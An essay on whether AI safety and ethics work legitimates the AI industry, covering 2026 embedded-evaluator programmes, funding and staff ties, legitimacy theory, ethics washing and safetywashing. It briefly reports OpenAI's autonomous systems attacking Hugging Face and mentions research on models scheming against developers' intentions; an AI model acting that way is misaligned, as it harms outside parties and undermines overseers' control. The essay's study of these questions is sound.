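# Do AI safety and ethics efforts legitimate the industry they are meant to constrain?

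## AI companies, the institutes around them, and how they are connected

AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A much smaller set of university centres, nonprofits and public bodies studies the models, tests them and advises governments on them, and the companies also employ their own staff to do this. The work consists of safety work, which aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems, and ethics work, which concerns fairness, rights, labour and power. Since the late 2010s, critics have argued that both give the companies credibility they have not earned, and so help them avoid binding rules. Defenders reply that the work changes what companies do, that lawmakers draw on it, and that much of it can only be done inside the companies.

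### The evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, as an example, and compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the plan "a fig leaf" and rejected the comparison, arguing that METR had about 35 employees, social ties to Anthropic's staff and no power that Anthropic could not take back.

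Sam Altman, Amodei's counterpart at OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more critically, as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

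METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Outside evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators, and their agreements vary considerably in how much they may see and publish.

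Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors in OpenAI's programme had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, wrote that the company was quietly backing out of "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI had let credible outsiders in without being forced to, but that the programme still fell short of what Altman had promised.

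These observers hardly disagree about the facts, but they judge them against different standards. Mowshowitz compares the programme both with Altman's promise and with having no outsiders in the building. Korbak compares it only with the promise, and Gyges compares Anthropic's version with a bank regulator who can send people to prison. Much of the wider dispute also depends on which standard people use.

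### The kinds of organisation

**In-house teams.** Each large AI company has staff who test its products and consider safety, ethics and legal compliance. OpenAI, for instance, has a Safety and Security Committee and a Safety Advisory Group. Under them, researchers build tests and monitors and write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people in such jobs see risks before anyone else does. They addressed this letter to the two oversight bodies after OpenAI fired all three of them, which shows that safety staff have this early view only as long as their employer keeps them on.

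**University centres.** Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology does policy research, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley works on the technical problem of building machines that defer to human wishes. A university gives a centre academic standing and students but not necessarily a budget, so the centre may seek funding from foundations, governments and companies.

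**Nonprofit research and evaluation groups.** METR and Transluce test models and publish their findings. *Artificial Power*, from the AI Now Institute in New York, is addressed to people who fight corporate consolidation and economic injustice, and urges them to take on the AI industry as a whole. The term "institute", meaning any university centre or nonprofit that studies, tests or advises on AI from outside the companies, therefore covers both groups that hope to improve the companies and groups that hope to shrink them. Commercial firms compete for some of the same work. The consultancy Accenture does evaluations for Anthropic, and Goodfire sells tools for analysing the internals of models.

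**Joint bodies.** Companies founded both the Partnership on AI, which also admits nonprofits and academics, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all companies. The evaluators have also recently formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations.

**Government institutes.** Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ technical staff to test AI models. They have tested largely by agreement with the companies rather than under a legal power to compel them, so their position is closer to METR's than one might expect of government offices.

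**Foundations.** Much of the money for independent safety work comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy; Longview Philanthropy is another. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main funders also invest in Anthropic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) sees a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluation groups, and staff move among all three. His charts show these connections but can't show whether any donor ever changed a finding, and he doesn't claim that they do. He argues that the public has reason to doubt evaluators with such connections.

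### Advocacy and integration

Critics single out two things that institutes do. One is advocacy, through open letters, policy advice and testimony to legislatures. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In May 2023 a one-sentence statement, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in a speech. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has testified before the US Senate about models that work against their developers' intentions.

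More than a hundred people, including professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton and Oxford and the heads of several evaluation groups, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every leading AI company to admit evaluators on terms that would protect their independence. They also wrote that embedding should complement other outside oversight and not replace it, which anticipates the critics' main worry. Some of the signatories run organisations that stood to receive the access they were asking for, so the letter was both policy advice and a bid for work.

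The other activity is integration, in which an institute's people work with or within a company. It takes several forms:

- *Joint research.* Before its placement at OpenAI, Apollo Research had worked with the company on stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, that is, a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.
- *Placements.* Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks.
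- *Boards and advisory posts.* Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former government official, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026.
- *Evaluation of internal systems.* For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each opened their most capable internal models to METR's staff.

Evaluation is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary contract work. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI go first to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. This looks to Mowshowitz a lot like a supplier doing a job for a client, though he was glad of the help.

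Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluators' reasons for working inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders could often test only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. But a company's staff may use a model for months before that, and some of the worst accidents could happen in those months. Risk also depends on things no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version existed, and according to Apollo, no test at the end of development could have caught it.

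An institute faces different risks when it campaigns alongside AI companies than when it works inside them. If it signs a letter with company executives, it lends its name to their description of the problem. Working on company premises gives it access that the company can withdraw.

### What passes between companies and institutes

| What passes | Direction | What the company gains | What the institute gains |
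|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | From companies, or from donors who own shares in them | Research it need not carry out itself; goodwill | Salaries and time |
| Computing credits | Company to institute | Outside researchers who know its products | Experiments too costly to run otherwise |
| Model access | Company to institute | Warning of faults its own staff missed | Evidence about systems the public can't see |
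| Staff | Both ways | People with practice in testing models | People who know how a company works |
| Data | Training records one way, test results the other | Findings it can use to fix a model | Material for research and reports |
| Reputation | Both ways | An outsider's word on its conduct | Standing with officials, donors and the press |

METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges objects that the companies sell this same use, and that at METR's scale it is worth millions of dollars. Whether it counts as payment is debatable, but it is valuable, and METR would have to find it elsewhere if relations with the companies soured.

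Staff move between AI companies and the institutes around them. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had been an intern there in 2019, led a team at the British government's institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, was a founding member of Apollo Research. Page Hedley went from OpenAI to posts at Georgetown's centre and at Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a member of the evaluators' forum. Bak-Coleman calls this a revolving door. Company and safety officials told Curi (2026), for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well placed to judge what models can do. Both readings can be true, because people mostly learn to examine frontier models by working on them, and few places outside the companies have such models.

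Reputation is harder to trace, though Anthropic has been fairly open about the exchange. The company wants to account for its decisions in public, but says it can't publish everything relevant because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. The public gets a judgement it could not have formed itself, and Anthropic gets a statement about its conduct that people will believe more readily than its own, provided they trust the evaluator. Critics think this transfer of belief, or legitimation, is the most valuable thing an institute can give, and that institutes give it too easily.

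### Chronology, 2016 to 2026

- **2016.** The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley in August. In September Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- **2017.** Foundations and private donors launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund in January. DeepMind opens an ethics unit in October, and the AI Now Institute opens at New York University in November.
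- **2018.** Two academic conferences on AI ethics, now known by the initials AIES and FAccT, hold their first meetings.
- **2023.** The two open letters appear in March and May. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum in July. Britain hosts a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November and sets up its AI Safety Institute; the United States announces one as well.
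- **2024.** The American institute starts work. Companies sign voluntary safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, and governments link their institutes in an international network.
- **2025.** Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **February and March 2026.** METR runs its pilot assessment of four companies' internal models.
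- **September 2026.** Amodei and Altman promise access to outside evaluators, the evaluators' forum publishes its letter, and six companies sign the White House accord.
- **October 2026.** OpenAI fires three safety researchers. METR starts work inside Anthropic.
- **November 2026.** OpenAI names its four embedded assessors.

### Safety and ethics as rival communities

AI safety and AI ethics research developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates both as organised fields to the mid-2010s. Safety research began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It drew much of its early thinking from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a sufficiently capable system could end humanity. Ethics research came out of older studies of technology and society, and grew as systems already in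 use visibly harmed particular groups of people.

AI safety and AI ethics papers still seldom engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how far they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two sets of concerns. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. This need not mean hostility, since a paper on bias in hiring software counts as disengaged if it never mentions safety research. Only 32 papers were attempts to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to be among them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a separate network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, also found few and fragile links between the fields.

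The quarrel is louder outside academic journals, where the AI safety and ethics communities have accused each other of serving industry. On the ethics side, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that talk of extinction drew politicians away from discrimination and deepfakes just as the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that several company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies.

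Safety advocates also make the reverse accusation, that dismissing the danger as hype helps AI companies because nobody will regulate a danger they think isn't real. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, contends that industry insiders and political groups want to keep AI unregulated, and so are spreading the story that safety is a corporate scheme. He is not criticising ethics researchers. The story he describes overlaps with Kayser-Bril's, but the people spreading it want the opposite outcome from Kayser-Bril.

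Not everyone takes a side between AI ethics and AI safety. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is among the best-known figures in AI ethics, signed the evaluators' letter of September 2026, as did Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned of extinction. In *The AI distraction machine*, the British policy thinker Geoff Mulgan (2026) makes the same criticism of both kinds of work. He writes that technology companies set up ethics centres in universities or turn attention to the safety of their models "nearly always as an alternative to government legislation".

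## What legitimation means, and how it differs from ethics washing, co-optation and capture

When METR reports on Anthropic's conduct, people who trust METR may come to trust Anthropic more. Critics object to this legitimation even where METR's staff are honest and the report is accurate, so their complaint differs from an accusation of lying. Legitimation also differs from "ethics washing", "co-optation" and "capture", though people who write about AI companies often use the four terms almost interchangeably. Evidence of one may not be evidence of another.

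### Legitimacy in the sociology of organisations

The German sociologist Max Weber brought legitimacy into social theory in the early twentieth century to explain why people obey rulers. Fear, habit and self-interest all produce obedience, but Weber thought them too unreliable to sustain a government for long. Stable rule also needs subjects who believe the ruler has a right to command. Weber studied whether people held this belief and left aside whether they were right to hold it.

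Later sociologists applied the idea to schools, hospitals and companies. Most use the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society. Suchman later co-wrote *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of some 1,300 publications, which dropped "desirable" from the definition because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. People can accept that a company has a right to exist without liking or admiring it.

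Since legitimacy is a perception, it can be mistaken. It is also general, which means that people who regard a company as legitimate don't check its acts one by one. Suchman distinguishes three kinds by what the belief rests on:

- **Pragmatic legitimacy** rests on the self-interest of the people judging. A software firm that builds its products on OpenAI's models has reason to treat OpenAI as a respectable business, whatever its safety record.
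- **Moral legitimacy** rests on approval of the organisation's conduct. Someone who thinks better of Anthropic for letting METR's staff into the building grants it legitimacy of this kind.
- **Cognitive legitimacy** rests on familiarity. Legislators grant it if they debate how private companies should test ever more capable models and it occurs to nobody to ask whether private companies should be building them.

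Safety and ethics work most obviously affects the industry's moral legitimacy. Its effect on cognitive legitimacy is harder to observe and could matter more, because people don't argue about what they all take for granted.

Deephouse and colleagues also sort organisations by how secure their legitimacy is. An organisation is "accepted" if nobody has looked at it closely for a while, and "proper" if someone has looked and approved. The other two categories are "debated" and "illegitimate". A long-established food company is accepted by its customers and proper in the eyes of the state's food inspectors. Acceptance is the more comfortable position, but it often depends on the recent approval of an influential body. AI companies are currently debated. An outside evaluator's approval could help them as a passed inspection helps the food company, by letting everyone else stop looking.

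How individuals reach these judgements is less settled. Many researchers have assumed that people rely mainly on "validity cues", signs that others already approve. Thaler (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, argues that people also consider whether an organisation fits the category they expect it to belong to. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors could influence people in both ways. METR's presence is a sign that competent people find Anthropic worth dealing with, and it also makes an AI company look more like a bank, a familiar kind of business that people expect to be supervised.

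Companies want legitimacy for its benefits. Deephouse and colleagues cite evidence that it helps organisations survive and raise money. They also note that a legitimate organisation has largely unquestioned freedom to go about its business, while one whose legitimacy is debated has less freedom and is monitored more closely. This freedom is what worries critics of AI companies.

### Structures that organisations adopt to be accepted

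Sociologists once assumed that organisations have departments, rules and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. But researchers who observed organisations directly kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers' decisions were not carried out. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations keep building such structures anyway because every society has ideas about what a well-run organisation looks like, and one that lacks the expected parts seems negligent or irrational, however well it does its work.

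Safety departments are among their examples. A company needs safety rules and No Smoking signs, whether or not it enforces them, to avoid being charged with negligence and, in the extreme case, having the state close its buildings. Companies also employ economists whose analyses perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses reassure investors and, if a plan fails, help managers show that they followed a prudent procedure.

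These structures often get in the way of the work because they are general and the work is specific. An organisation that needs both can loosen the connection between formal policy and daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't check their work closely. Goals become so vague that nobody can fail to meet them ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Accrediting bodies and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because that is easier than inspecting the work.

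Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where results are hard to judge. An education, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. AI safety is also hard to judge. Users can tell within an afternoon whether a model is useful, but a year without a catastrophe is little evidence that the safety department prevented one. The theory gives a reason to suspect the safety structures of AI companies before looking at any of them, but it doesn't show that they are decoupled.

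Meyer and Rowan's theory is less helpful for judging outside evaluation. They predict that organisations of this type will keep inspection to a minimum, so a company that invites inspectors in seems to be a counterexample. But they also allow that inspection can become ceremonial. Since the theory fits both a company that shuts evaluators out and one that lets them in, it can't show whether embedded evaluation is serious. That depends on what the evaluators can see and what they may publish.

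Critics who borrow Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling tend to leave out that the two accuse organisations of very little. They write that the confidence produced by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly. Research on technology companies is more critical. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) likens AI ethics staff to corporate privacy professionals. Earlier studies by Waldman found that the practices of these privacy professionals were often symbolic, achieving superficial compliance with regulation but doing little to protect consumers.

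### Co-optation and regulatory capture

The sociologist Philip Selznick introduced co-optation as a technical term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government created this agency in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the South. The agency faced powerful and possibly hostile local interests there. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers, and called this grass-roots democracy.

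Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people visible positions, so that they share responsibility for its decisions without having much power over them. In informal co-optation, it gives real power, usually quietly, to a group strong enough to harm it. The Tennessee Valley Authority's co-optation of agricultural interests was largely informal. It led the agency to retreat from its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and to side with its new partners against other federal agencies.

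People who say that AI companies have co-opted their critics nearly always mean formal co-optation. The distinction matters because in informal co-optation the critics also gain influence over the company. If an AI company had to give safety researchers real power to keep them quiet, the researchers would have got some of what they wanted.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulator can be captured whether or not people see it as legitimate. Whether AI companies have sought rules that serve them depends on their conduct in lawmaking, not on the credibility they get from safety work.

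Each of these things can happen without the others:

| Notion | What has to happen | A case without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | People come to believe, or go on believing, that an organisation's conduct is proper | A useful and reliable product makes its maker seem respectable |
| Decoupling | Daily practice departs from formal policy | Staff ignore a safety manual that the company has never mentioned in public |
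| Ethics washing | An organisation signals a commitment to ethics and doesn't act in line with it | A company breaks a pledge that nobody ever believed |
| Co-optation | An organisation absorbs critics so that they threaten it less | A company hires the leader of a protest group and tells no one |
| Regulatory capture | Rules or regulators come to serve the industry | Officials who hope for jobs in an industry weaken an obscure technical rule |

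### Ethics washing

The term "ethics washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that its conduct doesn't bear out. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, collected scholars' definitions of ethics washing. In April 2024 a large academic database held only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 of these defined it.

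In all the definitions of ethics washing, an organisation signals a commitment to ethics, but its intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match that signal. Some scholars focus on behaviour, such as exaggerating what the organisation does or breaking its stated commitments. Others focus on intention, such as talking about ethics to gain publicity or head off regulation. Several combine the two.

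Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing purely by behaviour. They want people with no inside knowledge of AI companies to be able to tell whether a company is serious, and outsiders can observe what a company does but not what its managers intend. They claim only that an assessment should rest on something an outsider can check, not that intentions are irrelevant to ethics washing in general.

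The choice of definition affects which companies are guilty of ethics washing. Suppose a company publishes safety commitments purely to avoid legislation, and then honours them all. This is ethics washing under a definition based on intention, but not under the behavioural definition. Critics who care mostly about the missing laws may find the behavioural definition unsatisfactory, but they object to such a company because its good behaviour reassures legislators, and "legitimation" already describes that effect.

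The behavioural definition also avoids a dispute about which ethical theory is correct, since it compares a company's conduct only with its own stated commitments. It leaves open how wide the gap between them has to be to count. Biddle and colleagues suggest considering both the size of the gap and the harm that could follow. For example, a company that overstates how carefully it tested a system for bias may contribute to a false arrest, which makes this worse than ordinary boasting.

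Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership from inside and outside the company. Biddle and colleagues judge an ethics office by whether it has power over other parts of its organisation, and they regard this one as merely symbolic. The episode also shows that ethics washing is at most an attempt at legitimation, which can fail. The journalist Karen Hao called it "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI, and it brought Google bad publicity instead of the credibility the company might have hoped for.

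Accusations of ethics washing can also go too far. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns of a tendency to equate ethics with company boards and self-regulation, and so to dismiss moral philosophy along with the public relations. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) adds that criticizing AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values that AI systems embody. Harcourt has an interest in the question as director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the sort of institute that critics have in mind, but that does not refute the argument.

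### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting something, often a gain in general capability, as progress in safety when it isn't. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gives a way to check for this in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

Ren and colleagues gathered the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, so the researchers could use a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to condense each model's results into a single capability score. Then, for each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the ranking of models on that benchmark followed their ranking by capability. Where the two rankings nearly coincide, a developer can improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

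Several well-known benchmarks turned out this way, including ETHICS, on which models judge everyday moral situations, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did no better, or did worse. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had helped create ETHICS, so the criticism applied partly to his own earlier work.

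Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the particular correlations are now of historical interest, but the reasoning still holds, within limits. If scores on a safety benchmark correlate closely with capability, they would probably have improved without safety work, and nobody should credit the improvement to that work. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. They concluded that safety researchers should pursue goals that can be separated from general capability. Safetywashing begins only when someone advertises a rising score as proof of greater care.

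### Ethics work as outsourced product research

James Steinhoff, who studies the political economy of AI, thinks that companies use AI ethics mainly for something other than disguise. He accepts that corporate AI ethics is ethics washing but doubts that this fully explains it. Many people who work on AI ethics are outside the large companies, and some are hostile to them, which would be odd if AI ethics were only a public relations exercise. Research on greenwashing also suggests that its audiences are not easily fooled.

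Steinhoff's alternative starts from a conflict between ethics and profit. A company in a competitive market has to seek profit, and he points out that even Karl Marx and the free-market economist Milton Friedman agreed on this. Ethics work can't remove the conflict, so companies use the parts of it that are compatible with profit. Steinhoff explains how they do this using the economist Cecilia Rikap's concept of a "subordinated innovation network". This is a scattered group of universities, start-ups, nonprofits and individuals whose research a large company steers without employing them, and whose results it turns into products. Ethics researchers identify what the public objects to in an AI product and design tools and procedures to address it. The company then adopts only the changes that make the product easier to sell.

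According to Rikap's work with Bengt-Åke Lundvall, Google had published 6,447 papers up to 2019, written with people from 3,397 other organisations. It shared 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications with another organisation. Steinhoff infers that Google keeps for itself what it learns from its partners. But the figures cover all of Google's research and don't show what happened to findings about ethics. Steinhoff says his argument is theoretical and needs empirical work.

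One of his own examples also counts against his thesis. Microsoft dismissed its Ethics and Society team in 2023, after the team had raised concerns about an image generator and while managers wanted OpenAI's models to reach customers very quickly. This supports his view that companies set ethics aside when it would slow them down. But if the team had been producing valuable product research, it is strange that Microsoft dismissed it. The thesis seems to fit some technical safety work better, such as the findings that Goodfire supplies to OpenAI's researchers.

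Parviainen, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs are the suppliers. On this account, the companies buy something they can use in argument, whereas Steinhoff sees them getting improvements to the product. Both can be true of the same lab, but testing Parviainen's claim requires looking at what companies tell legislators, while testing Steinhoff's requires looking at what changes in the software.

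### Four cases

**A sincere team whose advice the company ignores** is a case of decoupling. If the company advertises the team, it is also ethics washing by the behavioural definition, though the team's members may not be responsible for that. Biddle and colleagues say explicitly that a symbolic office may consist of well-intentioned people who give thoughtful advice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics staff in roughly this position. Their colleagues mostly approved of their goals, but power in their companies centred on launching new products, and they struggled to get their concerns prioritised. Without changes to company structure, they had to rely on persuasion and tact. Such a team legitimates its employer if outsiders hear of it and feel reassured, and its sincerity probably makes it more reassuring.

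An accurate, favourable audit of a company that behaves well legitimates the company without ethics washing or decoupling, and the public is better off for it. The only difficulty is that the reassurance may spread beyond what the audit covered. An audit covers certain systems over a certain period, while legitimacy, on Suchman's definition, is a general belief about the organisation. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz et al., 2022) describes "conditional legitimacy", a favourable judgement with constraints attached. An auditor may, for example, judge a model safe enough for use inside the company provided that monitoring continues. If a newspaper headline leaves out that condition, the company may get more credit than the auditor gave it.

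When a company advertises a critic's presence on its board, much depends on what the critic can do there. If the seat carries no power and the critic becomes quieter, this is Selznick's formal co-optation. If the critic can block decisions and still speaks in public, the company has accepted a constraint. The company is seeking legitimacy through the advertisement in both cases, and outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. The critic's own account is not decisive either, because a critic who became more moderate after learning how the company works might describe the change in the same words as one who did so because criticism is awkward among colleagues.

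A company that does harm and makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing, according to Biddle and colleagues, because it has signalled nothing. It may still have plenty of legitimacy, whether pragmatic, if its products are useful, or cognitive, if people see it as a normal part of the economy. Criticising companies only for hypocrisy therefore has a weakness, because the safest policy for a company is then to make no commitments it could break.

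### Deserved and undeserved legitimacy

Legitimacy rests on a belief about a company's conduct, and that belief can be true or false. A company deserves its legitimacy to the extent that it behaves as people think it does and that behaviour really is proper. The legitimacy that the well-behaved company gains from the audit is deserved, except where the public's confidence extends beyond what the auditor examined. The ignored safety team produces undeserved legitimacy, because people believe that someone is restraining the company when no one is.

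People can agree on all the facts about a company and still disagree about whether it deserves its legitimacy. The sociologists Paul Hirsch and John Andrews distinguished performance challenges from value challenges, a distinction Deephouse and colleagues take up. In a performance challenge, critics say an organisation isn't doing what it is supposed to do; in a value challenge, they say it shouldn't be doing it at all. Evaluators such as METR can answer performance challenges by finding out whether a company's safeguards work. They have no comparable way to answer someone who thinks that no private company should build systems that might escape human control, or that the industry concentrates too much power however carefully it operates. That critic would think that even an accurate, favourable report on the safeguards helps an enterprise that ought not to exist.

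People who work on safety or ethics can't rebut the charge of legitimation by pointing to their good faith, because the charge concerns how their work affects what other people believe, and honest people have that effect at least as readily as cynics do. But showing that a company gained legitimacy from such work doesn't show that anything is wrong. A hospital that publishes accurate figures on its low death rate also gains legitimacy, and patients have good reason to trust it more.

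## The argument that safety and ethics work legitimates the industry

A company does nothing wrong merely by gaining legitimacy from safety or ethics work, so critics have to show something more. Their full argument has four premises:

1. AI companies need legitimacy.
2. Safety and ethics work supplies it.
3. The work constrains the companies too little to earn it.
4. The legitimacy weakens pressure for binding rules.

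Critics seldom assert all four premises in one place, and the argument has weak, middle and strong versions. The weak version is that companies need legitimacy and that safety and ethics work gives them some (premises 1 and 2). The middle version adds that the companies haven't earned this legitimacy, because the work constrains them too little (premises 1 to 3). The strong version, which rests on all four premises, is that the work on balance shields the industry.

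The weak claim, that safety and ethics work lends AI companies legitimacy, is easy to grant. Anthropic comes close to granting it when it explains that evaluators vouch for conduct the company can't fully disclose. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether the work constrains the companies and whether it prevents legal regulation.

The strong claim needs both of these disputed premises. If safety teams restrained companies about as well as a statute would, and legislators were reassured and dropped the statute, pressure for law would have fallen but the public would have lost little. The strong claim also assumes, though critics rarely spell this out, that the rules the work delayed or weakened would have done more good than the work itself. Whether that is true depends on which rules were being considered and how likely they were to pass.

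### The critique in its original statements

In 2018, policymakers agreed that they had to do something about digital technology, but not on what to do. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that "ethics" appealed to them as a soft alternative to law, and that it had become the new name for industry self-regulation. One of his examples is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

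Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already has legal force, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for applying it to digital technology. Turning rights into ethical advice leaves people with "potential fundamental rights" that they can't enforce in court. The Commission also threatened stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it. Wagner points out that this gives anyone who wants binding rights a reason to violate the voluntary ones often and in public.

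Wagner argues mainly for premise 4, that ethics work weakens pressure for law. His essay is only a few pages long, and its examples illustrate the idea without measuring any effect. He also describes governments as already unable or unwilling to regulate when they turn to ethics. If that is right, ethics partly fills a gap lawmakers had already left, and Wagner has to assume that they would have filled it themselves without the ethics work.

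Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's guidelines. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count the lobbying associations with the companies, which gives industry 26 seats, half the group.

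Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines". The final guidelines, which are not binding, contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refer to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late.

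Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He called such debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

Metzinger's account is good evidence for premise 3, that the work constrains companies too little. He saw the drafting himself, and the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some of the text, agreed with his account (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). It is weaker evidence that ethics work prevented legislation. The delay in the group's work on legislation lasted some months, and the deadline is an ordinary explanation for it. The deletion of a phrase also does not prove that anyone organised the debate to prevent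 regulation.

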